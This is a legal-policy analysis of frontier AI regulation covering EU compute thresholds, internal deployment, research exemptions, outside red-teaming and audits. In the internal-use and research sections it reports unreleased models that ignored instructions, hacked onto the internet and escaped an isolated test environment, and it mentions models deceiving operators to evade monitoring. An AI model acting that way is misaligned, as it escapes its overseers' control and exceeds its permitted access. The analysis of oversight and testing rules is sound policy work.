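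The final section on modifiers leaves out this addition test. The firm that added 2×10^24 FLOP to a 9×10^24 FLOP model therefore falls below the one-third threshold, which is 3×10^24. The Commission could still argue that taking a model past 10^25 FLOP is itself a significant change in systemic risk. Its reasoning from April supports that argument, but a firm that relied on the one-third figure would have reason to feel misled.

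### What counts as training compute

Whether a model reaches a FLOP threshold depends on which computing developers must count. For systemic-risk models, they must generally count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. For other general-purpose models, they count only computing that directly updates the model's parameters.

| Counted for a systemic-risk model | May be left out |
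|---|---|
| Computing that updates the model's parameters | Evaluation and red-teaming that do not improve the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including discarded examples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training that produced weights merged into the model or used as its starting point | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
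| | Failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something |

If a developer generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the best ten.

Developers may estimate the total from their use of chips or from the model's design. For large models of the usual type, the April paper gives a simple approximation:

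C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters active at each step, and D is the number of training examples, which for text are tokens, or pieces of words. If the lab trained a model with a trillion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3×10^26 FLOP. The software firm's 6×10^24 FLOP would correspond to one trillion tokens.

The formula also explains why the European Commission chose a proportion over a fixed amount. When a modifier retrains a model of the same size, P is the same in both calculations and cancels out, so the modifier crosses the threshold by using more than a third as much data as the original developer. For the lab's model, a third is nearly 17 trillion tokens. A fixed number of FLOP would have covered modifiers of large models who used comparatively little data.

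Estimates may be off by up to 30%, which matters near a threshold. A modifier that could not find the original figure and estimated its own work at 3×10^24 FLOP would be under the fallback line, although it might have used as much as 3.9×10^24.

### The incentives in the counting rules

Leaving out evaluation and red-teaming is sensible. If tests counted, a developer close to a threshold could avoid stricter duties by testing less.

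The treatment of distillation is harder to defend. A company that trains a small model to imitate the lab's can ignore the 3×10^26 FLOP used to train the lab's model. It must count the compute used for its own training and, unless the lab model's answers are public, the compute used to generate them. The small model might total 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the systemic-risk threshold, while keeping many of the abilities that led the Commission to regulate the large one. Hacker and Holweg would instead presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has inherited its capabilities, unless there is evidence that it has not. The Commission can already designate such models individually as posing systemic risk.

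The rule on synthetic data gives firms a reason to publish it. If half of the software firm's 6×10^24 FLOP went into generating invented loan files, publishing the files would reduce its count to 3×10^24, below the fallback line. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other material online. Few firms would give competitors valuable data just to lower their count, but one slightly over a threshold might.

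### Compute as a measure of changed risk

The main criticism of the one-third test, which also applies to the American thresholds, is that the size of a modification has little to do with the danger it adds. One firm might remove a model's safeguards with a millionth of the original compute. Another might use half the original compute to teach the model Finnish and Estonian, which would make it more useful but hardly more dangerous. Only the second firm would exceed the one-third threshold. The hate-speech chatbot that Hacker and Holweg use to show why modifiers must be covered would almost certainly fall below it too.

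The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It chose the measure because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and small firms need a simple way to find out whether they have duties. In April it had also called performance tests too immature to serve as reliable legal criteria. It expects few modifications to exceed the compute threshold currently and describes the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

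Another of the Commission's reasons is that a modification that uses a lot of compute has usually used a lot of data. This argument is stronger than critics tend to allow, because it makes compute a reasonable measure for the provider duties that concern copyright and training data. Compute is a much weaker measure for systemic risk, but the Commission uses the same one-third line for both.

In principle the Commission could still act against the person who stripped out the safeguards, because its general standard includes a significant change in systemic risk and compute is only an indicator. But the Commission says on its question-and-answer page that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. A small firm reading that page would conclude that it was not a provider. The April paper went further and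 assumed that no downstream modification at that time significantly changed systemic risk. If the Commission brought a case against a low-compute modifier, the modifier would cite the Commission's own words in its defence.

Hacker, a law professor, and Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford, call FLOP thresholds crude but say the same of alternatives such as benchmark scores and parameter counts. They propose a hybrid test that keeps a compute threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured check of whether a modification introduces new risks or worsens existing ones. They also borrow an engineering method that ranks possible failures by how severe they are, how often they occur and how easy they are to detect.

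For the software firm, such a check would cover matters that the 2% figure doesn't measure. In one of their examples, a chatbot that assesses eligibility for car insurance discriminates against some customers because the company's past data was biased. Fine-tuning on old loan decisions could cause the same problem. From December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will generally require the firm to deal with this problem, so the hybrid test would then add fairly little. It would add much more for the modifier who strips out safeguards, because a general chatbot without them is not automatically a high-risk system.

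A scan would be a less predictable test than compute. A firm can calculate its compute before it starts, but two careful people can scan the same modification and disagree about its consequences. The firm would also be judging its own work and would have a reason to find nothing wrong. If every fine-tuning project needed a scan, the burden would fall on the thousands of small modifiers that the Commission wanted to spare.

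Developers could reduce some of this uncertainty by keeping the unmodified model available for comparison, as Hacker and Holweg recommend. If the lab's model gave similar assessments of two loan applicants and the software firm's version did not, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. The firm could run that test only while the lab still offered the original.

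## Use inside the company that built the model, 2025–2026

Most of the duties described so far begin when a developer supplies a model to someone else. But AI companies use their strongest models for their own research and coding before releasing them, and may never release some. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and that Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 before its training finished. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

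Internal versions can also be riskier than customer versions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that staff often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may be able to read and change the company's code and start training runs. One of the models in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 was a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. The day before announcing that breach, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back another unreleased model, which had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

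Suppose the lab in the running case finishes its model in March, gives its staff access in April and releases the model in October. It also uses 2×10^26 FLOP to train a second model, the research model, which only its own researchers will ever use.

### "Own use" and commercial use in the EU Act

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. In a chapter of a legal commentary on the Act, Pistillo sets out the arguments for and against reading the Act to cover it. He treats AI systems and general-purpose models separately because the Act's scope clause does.

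The simplest way to bring internal AI systems under the Act is through Article 3(11), under which supplying a system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, as it does in other EU product law. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company. So if the lab builds a coding assistant on its new model and gives it to engineers in a Dublin office, it has put a system into service.

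Pistillo's second route is less convincing. It relies on Articles 3(9) and 3(10), under which supplying a system for use "in the course of a commercial activity" can place it on the market. The EU's 2023 regulation on products linked to deforestation defines the same phrase to include use in a trader's own business. If that meaning carries over, the Dublin engineers' use would be commercial use. Pistillo also cites the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which list a model used for "internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. But he admits that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves little difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

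The Act also applies to deployers located in the EU and to systems whose output is used there. If the lab ran a research agent in California and sent the agent's findings to staff in Dublin, the rule on output could apply even though the agent never ran in Europe. A lab with no European staff that kept the system and its output outside the EU would probably fall outside all these rules for its internal use.

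If the rules covered an internal tool as an AI system, the lab would take on few extra duties. A coding assistant is not high-risk, though a tool that ranked the lab's own job applicants would be. The heavier duties come from the rules on systemic-risk models.

### How a model reaches the market without leaving the lab

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers who place general-purpose models on the market. It mentions putting into service only for systems, so a lab could argue that a model used by its own staff is outside the Act. Pistillo's main answer relies on recital 97:

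1. Raw weights are of little use to the lab's staff, so the lab builds the model into a system with an interface, computing power and access to company code.
2. When staff in the EU start to use that system, the lab has put it into service.
3. According to recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider integrates it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service.
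4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although nobody outside the lab has used the model.

The first step is a fairly safe claim about how companies work. Pistillo gives the example of AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Google used the agent to improve its data centres, chip design and the training of those same models.

The third step is easier to attack, because EU courts use recitals to interpret an article but do not let them override one. Pistillo relies on this rule when he argues that another recital cannot widen the Act's research exemption. The lab could similarly argue that Article 2(1)(a) leaves out putting models into service, and that a recital cannot add it. Pistillo's best reply is that recital 97 only explains what placing a model on the market means. He also finds it strange that, under the lab's reading, the Act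 would cover a company's narrower and usually less capable internal systems but not its internal general-purpose models or the systems built on them.

### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the most obvious defence for a company using its own model, though Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A retailer that trained a modest general-purpose model to summarise its meetings would qualify. The lab would have more trouble qualifying because its engineers use the model to write the software that customers pay for.

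The lab cannot use this defence anyway if its models pose systemic risk. The recital makes an exception for such models, which should always be subject to the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. Both of the lab's models were trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes they pose systemic risk.

The lab could also argue that the research model is not a general-purpose model, because Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Only a general-purpose model can be a systemic-risk model, so if the exclusion applies, the Commission cannot rely on the word "always". The Commission would answer that the lab placed the research model on the market when it built the model into a working system, which brings the dispute back to Pistillo's third step. The lab's argument is weaker for the first model, because its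 engineers use that model for ordinary product work as well as research between April and October, and recital 97 limits the exclusion to models used solely for research, development and prototyping.

No court has settled this. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, takes a similar view to Pistillo's and warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

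### The two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company built and deployed for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The lab's first model does not qualify because the lab also sells it. The research model has a single purpose, so the dispute would be over whether using AI to build better AI is "scientific".

The Act does not define the word, but recital 25 contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo looks for the difference in the EU's chemicals law, known as REACH, which draws a similar line. Scientific research there takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research develops a product or scales up its production. He takes two tests from this, scale and purpose, and applies them to AI:

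| Probably scientific | Probably product-oriented |
|---|---|
| Training a small model with a deliberate flaw, to see whether safety training removes it | Improving reinforcement learning to fix weaknesses in current products |
| Training a simplified model to study how its internal computations work | Getting more work out of the company's chips |
| Simulating how a fruit fly walks and flies | Using a model to design and train its successor |

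The last entry on the right describes the research model. It follows from Pistillo's reasoning, under which the exemption would not cover that model.

The analogy with chemicals has limits, as Pistillo accepts. Research can be scientific even on an enormous scale, as it is at the Large Hadron Collider. The purpose test is unreliable too, because a general finding about how networks learn may end up in the next commercial model. A lab would prefer to use the preamble to the EU's data protection law, which interprets scientific research broadly to include technological development and privately funded work. Under that definition, the research model would have a good claim to the exemption.

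Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. It covers only work on the system or model itself, so it does not exempt all of a lab's internal work. While the lab is testing its new model in March, the exemption applies. Once engineers in Dublin rely on the model in April, the lab has put a system into service and the exemption for that system ends, even if the engineers are using it to develop something else. Their work on the next model is still exempt.

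It is not always clear when a company stops testing a model and starts using it. During late-stage training, Anthropic's staff used successive versions of Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation," which is partly testing and partly ordinary work. Pistillo leaves open which pre-deployment activities the exemption covers.

These arguments matter less for a model that the lab later releases. Signatories to the EU's code of practice are asked to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release, so the lab could not ignore what its first model did between April and October. The research model is never released, and if the lab's reading is right, the Act's duties for models never apply to it.

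The Commission planned to publish guidance on several parts of the Act during 2026, and stakeholders asked it to clarify the research exemptions, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*. Their requests concerned areas such as pre-clinical research and medical products, so any clarification might not cover AI labs in much detail.

### Three gaps in four frameworks

Kwon and Casper compared the EU Act and its code of practice with SB 53, the RAISE Act and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. In January 2026 they reported three gaps. It is often unclear whether a rule covers internal use. Assessments tend to take place at fixed points, while internal systems change continuously. Regulators also lack the information to find out which internal systems exist. Because the paper examines legal texts and not what companies do, it can show where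 a company could escape oversight but not whether any company has.

Their example of the second gap is a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily in February, by fine-tuning it and connecting it to new tools. By March its abilities may be quite different, although no single change was large. The American state laws require periodic summaries of internal risks, but between summaries the company decides which changes matter. The EU's code relies less on fixed dates and calls for an updated report when a model's capabilities change materially, for instance through new tools or more computing power to run on. The provider still judges what is material, and could dismiss each of 30 small changes as immaterial without considering their combined effect.

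The third gap is the hardest to close by redrafting a definition. When a company releases a model, customers, journalists and rivals examine it. They can't examine a model used only inside the company, so the regulator may not know there is anything to ask about. New York's registration rule identifies the large developers but not the models they use internally. California has no register, though it protects some employees who report dangers.

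Kwon and Casper are probably too pessimistic about how much EU regulators would learn about internal-only systems. They write that regulators would mostly receive a general description of a company's safety process, because the code requires detailed reports only when a provider places a model on the market. But they also accept Pistillo's reading of recital 97, under which most models in internal use count as placed on the market. If that reading is right, providers should also have to submit detailed reports on those models.

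### A duty to "participate" in federal testing

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the federal bill in the comparison, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025. It would set up a programme in the Department of Energy to test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Section 4(a) would oblige developers to "participate in the program", which means taking part in government testing and handing over code, training data and model weights on request. This is a much narrower sense of participation than helping to build or run a system.

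The bill defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and the definition applies as soon as a company takes steps to begin the training run. The lab would be a developer of both its models, though it might argue that a model used only for research is not for use in commerce. The government could reply that the research model helps make products the lab sells across the country. The software firm might also be a developer if fine-tuning the lab's model for credit decisions "substantially modifies" it.

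The definition of "deploy" is narrower. A developer deploys a system by releasing it, selling it or otherwise providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Section 4(b) bans anyone from deploying a system without complying with section 4(a). If the lab refused to take part in the tests, it could not lawfully release its first model in October. The ban would not affect the research model, because the lab never intends to let that model out of its custody, and daily use by its own researchers would not count as deployment.

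The lab would still face a penalty, because Section 4(c) sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violating either the duty to participate or the ban. Refusing to have the research model tested would cost at least $365 million a year, nearly three quarters of the revenue of a lab that earned $500 million. Kwon and Casper's summary table overstates the gap when it lists systems used only within a company as having no enforcement mechanism. They argue more convincingly elsewhere in the paper that the government might never detect the violation. The bill has no register of developers, and the Department of Energy can request weights only from a company that it knows has a covered system.

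The bill also gives the government little power over a company that cooperates. If the Department tested the research model and found that it deceived its operators, the programme would send the lab a formal report and could recommend ways to contain the model, but nothing in the bill would require the lab to stop using it. The bill would not prevent release either, because a developer complies with section 4(a) by taking part and supplying what the Department asks for. It could therefore deploy a model that had done badly in every test.

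The bill went to the Senate's commerce committee. In mid-September 2026 its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. They argued in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, but other legislation may still adopt its approach. A 2026 U.S. Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, the *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos* Act, uses the same headings for its sections on the obligation to participate and the evaluation programme.

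### "Extensive" internal use in California and New York

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act do not count internal use as deployment either, but they add separate duties for it. A company's status under both laws depends on training, not release, so a large lab has these duties for the research model too.

The lab's published safety framework must explain how the lab assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the lab's oversight. When the lab reports a critical safety incident, it must say whether internal use was involved. It must also send summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. In California, the summaries are due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the lab chooses, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

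The public sees much less of this than the state does. It can read how the lab says it handles such risks, but not what the lab found. The transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model externally, so the lab would never publish one for the research model. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that late amendments removed assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure rules and made the summaries confidential.

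Under both laws, the framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". If 40 of the company's researchers try the model in April, 600 engineers use it daily in May and automated agents run it all night in June, extensive use could have begun in any of those months. Kwon and Casper suggest several measures, including how long or how much staff use the model, how closely it is connected to other systems and how much the company relies on its output. These measures could give different answers for the same model.

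Neither statute explains the omission. A likely reason is that a release happens on a particular day, while use inside a company grows gradually, so any cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary. A simple numerical threshold would also go out of date. A threshold of 500 employees, for instance, would miss 20 researchers who direct thousands of copies of a model.

In practice, each company can define "extensive" use for itself. The lab might write in its framework that use is extensive once more than half of its technical staff have access. It would then have to follow that rule or risk a penalty, and anyone could read the rule and object. The state might argue that the word has its own meaning in the statute and that a company cannot set the threshold as high as it likes. New York's regulator has a better chance of settling the question because it can write rules.

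The word "extensive" affects when the company must review its assessments. The duties to manage internal risks and to send summaries to the state refer simply to "internal use", so a lab could not avoid them by keeping its use below some level. Kwon and Casper therefore go too far when they describe extensive use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations. A bigger weakness is that the state receives only summaries, without the test data behind them, and neither law gives it an independent way to check them. The Carnegie Endowment sees the provision on models that evade oversight as a response to growing concern about advanced systems. In their November 2026 report, Ziosi and colleagues add that California will have to respond to the possibility that AI fully automates AI research, which would happen largely through internal use.

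### The case for leaving research outside

Researchers have good reasons to want an exemption. Many of their experiments fail, and a company that had to assess and document every experimental model would run fewer of them. Kwon and Casper, who favour more oversight, accept that a badly drawn line could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments, that companies have real trade secrets to protect, and that a report to a regulator can leak.

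Safety research has a particular claim to exemption because it sometimes needs dangerous models. Researchers have trained models with hidden backdoors to find out whether ordinary safety training would remove them. A duty to reduce the model's risks would make little sense there, since researchers are studying those risks. Under recital 25, as the AI Act Explorer reproduces it, all research and development, including exempt research, should follow recognised ethical and professional standards and applicable EU law.

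Most small projects already fall below the size thresholds for the duties on frontier and systemic-risk models. One of Pistillo's examples of scientific research is a model that OpenAI trained to study its internal workings, with a design similar to the now outdated GPT-2. A university group doing similar work would use far less than 10^25 FLOP. The research exemption therefore matters most to companies doing research with very large models. These companies have the most money to spend on compliance, and their models are the most likely to cause serious harm.

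The argument for an exemption also assumes that researchers can contain what they study. The chemicals rules make controlled conditions part of the definition of scientific research, whereas Article 2(6) refers only to purpose. The OpenAI models that breached Hugging Face had escaped an isolated test environment. If a company built a model solely for scientific tests of that kind, an exemption based on purpose could still apply after the model escaped.

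## Outside testers and researchers, 2024–2026

Labs also let outsiders examine their models, so that people without a stake in the launch can look for dangers the staff missed. In the running case, the tester gets access a few weeks before the lab releases its model. The lab needs to know whether giving that access counts as deploying the model, and the tester needs to know whether using the model brings any duties. A careless definition could discourage testing, because labs would show unfinished models to fewer people if each one counted as a customer, and universities would hesitate to test models if doing so made them regulated companies.

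### The evaluation exception in American law

California's SB 53 defines "deploy" to include making a frontier model available to a third party, unless the access is "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", according to the text AGORA reproduces. A lab can therefore let a tester query the model, or even give the tester a copy of the weights, before publishing a transparency report.

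The word "primary" in California's present standard leaves room for mixed purposes. The vetoed *SB 1047* was stricter about models that posed an unreasonable risk. According to the summary printed with the bill, it would have barred a developer from using such a model for any purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model or to legal compliance. A trial that was nine-tenths testing and one-tenth ordinary work would have failed that standard but could meet the present one.

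New York copied the exception word for word, as the New York State Senate text shows. The version of the bill that the Illinois Senate passed, published by the Illinois General Assembly, adds "researching", so the exception covers "researching, developing, or evaluating" the model. That helps a university group that wants to study how a model represents grammar but not to evaluate its safety. It does not help a biologist who uses the model to study proteins, because the model is only a tool in that research.

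The exception removes only the duties that begin with deployment. The lab is already a frontier developer, so it must still report a critical safety incident that happens during a test. For example, it would have to notify the state if the tester lost control of the model and someone was hurt. Under a separate allowance, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring does not count as an incident if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour.

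None of the three laws makes a tester a regulated party, because they define a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Some testers fine-tune a model to find out how dangerous it would be without its safeguards, but on the more natural reading they, like the software firm, are not frontier developers. New York also exempts its accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that California has no equivalent. A university would need the exemption if it trained its own frontier model, but not if it only tested other people's models.

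A tester that learns of an incident has no duty to report it, but may do so through the reporting channel that each state must set up and open to the public. The clauses on these channels do not mention confidentiality agreements, so a tester that had signed one would want a lawyer's advice before reporting.

### A customer pilot that also produces test results

Suppose the lab gives the bank six weeks of access before release. Whether the lab has deployed the model under SB 53 depends on how they set up the trial.

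| The pilot | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Analysts run the model on 500 old loan files with known outcomes and send the lab its errors | Evaluation |
| 400 employees use the model for their daily letters, and the lab collects their ratings | Deployment |
| 20 employees use it for real work under a test plan agreed with the lab, and report every week | Uncertain |

The 400 letter-writers may well produce more data than the analysts. But they would use the model the same way if nobody read their ratings, which suggests that evaluation is a by-product. SB 53 does not explain how to identify a primary purpose. A court could reasonably consider whether the lab would have given access without expecting any results, whether the bank paid, and whether access ended when the test did.

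The bank's testing might also fall outside the exception, which covers evaluation of the frontier model. A bank that wants to know whether the model will save it money is arguably evaluating a purchase. The lab could answer that customers' feedback helps it finish the model, which would count as "developing".

The lab has a commercial reason to call the pilot an "evaluation". If the pilot counts as deployment, the lab must publish the transparency report by the first day, and rivals would learn about the model six weeks early. The exception doesn't limit the number of users or the length of a trial, so a lab could try to present a "research preview" open to a million people as one large evaluation, though a court would probably not accept that.

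The EU AI Act's exemption for testing before release, in Article 2(8), does not cover testing in real-world conditions. If the pilot used the software firm's unreleased credit system to score real loan applicants, the firm would have to follow Article 60's rules, including getting the participants' informed consent. The 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council extends this form of testing to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A small trial with a sincere research purpose can therefore fall outside the EU exemption because it involves real applicants, while California's exception might still cover access to the underlying model.

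### Whether a red-teamer is a "deployer" in the EU

The AI Act's definitions contain no counterpart to California's exception. A lab that gives an outside organisation early access can still argue that it has not placed the model on the market. Under the Commission's Blue Guide, a manufacturer that hands over pre-production units for testing has not placed them on the market, and Article 2(8) also supports the lab's argument.

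Testers' own legal position is less secure once a system is on sale. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave, seem to fit every part of the Act's definition of a deployer. For example, a research group that subscribes to a chatbot and spends a month trying to get weapons advice from it is using the system professionally and deciding for itself how to use it.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,901 AI incidents by who provided and who deployed the system. Its coding rules treat a journalist, researcher or red-teamer who tests a system already on the market as its deployer. A provider that tests its own system before release also counts as the deployer. In one example, a study found that five companies' speech recognition made more errors with Black speakers. The paper lists the companies as providers and the Stanford researchers who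 measured the errors as deployers.

That is an odd position for the people who discovered the problem, but it follows from the wording. It isn't a legal ruling, because Allmendinger and colleagues took the two roles from Article 3 but describe the rules for applying them as their own. Their rule also doesn't settle the running case, in which an outside organisation tests the system before release. If the tester follows the lab's test plan on the lab's computers, the system is arguably under the lab's authority. A tester that designs its own attacks looks more like a deployer, although the exemption for testing before release should then protect it.

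For most systems, being classed as a deployer places little burden on a tester. The 2026 amendment reduced deployers' general duty to taking measures that support their staff's understanding of AI. High-risk systems are more of a problem because, from December 2027, their deployers must also follow the provider's instructions. A red-teamer who bought the credit system and fed it contradictory applications to find where it failed would be deliberately ignoring those instructions. The exemption for scientific research would not apply, because it covers systems built solely for research and the credit system is a commercial product. A regulator seems unlikely to pursue such a case, but a supplier embarrassed by the results might well complain.

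### Tests that need permission from the law

Being a deployer matters more under the EU's new bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. A deployer breaks these rules by using a system for the purpose of making such material, and a red-teamer checks the safeguards by testing whether the system will make it.

Testers can mostly avoid the problem when they work with images of adults. The ban covers identifiable people who have not consented, so a tester can use photographs of a colleague who has explicitly agreed, or images of a person who does not exist. Neither option works for child abuse imagery, because a child cannot consent and the amendment's preamble counts wholly synthetic material as abuse material too. Many countries make it a crime to create or possess such images for any reason. A lab can promise not to sue the tester, but it cannot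 make these acts legal.

A developer must have safeguards that demonstrably work, but the most direct way to show that they work could expose its own staff to prosecution. Counting how often a system refuses a request is safer, but does not reveal what the system would produce for someone who got past the refusal.

Recital 13 of the amendment states that the ban on child abuse material should not prevent the supply or use of a system where a "without right" defence applies under national law. The phrase comes from the EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, which requires countries to punish certain acts when someone commits them "without right". The recital's examples include police work and legitimate red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the ban.

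The protection is narrower than it first looks:

- It depends on national law, so a tester might be safe in one member state and exposed in another.
- The red-teaming it describes is for assessing compliance with this particular ban. A researcher studying how offenders use image generators would need some other justification.
- The example is in the preamble, and the preamble also leaves prosecution under other criminal law open.

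In November 2025 the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers designate AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, as authorised testers who could check whether models can produce abuse images. It also promised expert advice on safeguards to stop illegal material leaking and to look after researchers who might see it.

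A list of authorised testers gives the organisations on it more certainty than recital 13 does, because they know before they start that the work is lawful. It also keeps the number of people handling such material small. But it doesn't help anyone who is not on the list, so a university researcher with a good idea and no designation would be in the same legal position as before.

### Safe harbours, from the 2024 letter to evaluation contracts

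Even in routine red-teaming, testers worry about lawsuits and losing their accounts. Companies' terms of service often forbid users to bypass safeguards, which is what red-teamers try to do. In the United States, testers may also face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, or under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks. *FLARE-AI* (2026) notes that exemptions from section 1201 give researchers only limited protection.

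In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from account suspension. Hundreds of people signed an accompanying open letter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* took up the argument in 2025, including the concern that terms of service deter independent research, but SB 53 contains no safe harbour for testers.

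Later proposals keep both protections and set out the conditions in more detail. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) rejects blanket immunity but would protect good-faith testing under rules of engagement disclosed in advance. Testers would have to show that they met the conditions, and disputes about this could be settled afterwards. Companies could act without waiting for legislation by publishing permission to test on their websites, naming a channel for reports and promising not to retaliate.

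Deciding afterwards whether work counts as legitimate research makes it harder for an attacker to escape liability by calling the attack research. But honest researchers cannot be sure they are protected while they work, and that uncertainty was much of the original problem. Detailed rules of engagement would reduce that uncertainty.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) suggests writing the safe harbour into the contract between a developer and its evaluator. The contract would state which activities are protected, when protection ends, and what each side does if a court demands confidential information. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften its conclusions, so the safe harbour could improve the findings as well as protect the evaluator. The paper acknowledges that such terms make agreements slower and more expensive to negotiate. A large evaluator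 can absorb the delay and expense, but a three-person non-profit might not be able to.

A contract would suit the tester in the running case because the lab invited it in. It would not protect a researcher who finds a flaw in the released model without asking permission. A public promise of the kind in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cover that researcher, but only against action by the company that made it. The promise would not bind prosecutors or other firms whose systems the test happens to reach.

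A lab and an outside tester can also disagree about what counts as authorised research. Suppose a security firm tests a lab's business systems without an invitation, gets in and reports the flaw. The lab objects that the firm broke the rules of the lab's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The firm replies that it followed the usual standards of security research.

Both could be right, because a company's bounty rules may be stricter than the norms of the profession. A safe harbour tied to the company's published rules would favour the lab. One tied to good-faith research would give the security firm a better argument, but a judge would have to work out what the profession accepts. Companies understandably want to set the limits on testing their own systems, but a company that sets them alone can rule out the tests it would find most embarrassing. *Frontier AI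 Auditing* offers a compromise in which an independent standards body for AI auditors would write best practices that a safe harbour could refer to.

The evaluation exception in the definition of "deploy" would be irrelevant to such a dispute, because it covers only access that a developer chooses to give for work on a frontier model.

### The auditors Illinois will require from 2028

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of large frontier developers. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance.

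The Senate's version of the bill defines the auditor mainly by competence and independence. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier-model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, and AI safety has no equally settled standards. Neither the lab nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The lab pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

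It is unclear whether the tester could take the job. If it earned most of its income from testing the lab's models, a critic could call that a financial interest, while the lab would point out that the bill allows payment for services. The tester would also partly be reviewing its own work, because the audit covers the lab's safety framework, which must describe how the lab uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The bill does not expressly forbid this, but the report must explain how the auditor manages conflicts of interest.

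The auditor checks whether the lab followed the law and its own framework, not whether the model is dangerous, so a lab with a weak framework could pass by following it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the act. The Senate's text is narrower because it refers to "this Section", which contains the rules on frameworks and transparency reports but not those on reporting incidents.

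The lab must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require the auditor to read them on its premises, without taking notes or making copies. The auditor then reports on compliance, any material deviations and the lab's internal controls. Within 30 days, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

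Even this mandatory access does not quite fit the evaluation exception. An auditor who needs to try out an unreleased model does so mainly to evaluate the company's compliance, whereas the exception is for evaluating the model. A court would very likely overlook the difference, but a few more words in the definition would have removed the doubt.

Only large frontier developers are liable under the act's penalty clause, which lets the state fine them for failing to have the audit done. An auditor that signed a careless report could not be fined under that clause. SB 1047 would have gone further by forbidding auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations.

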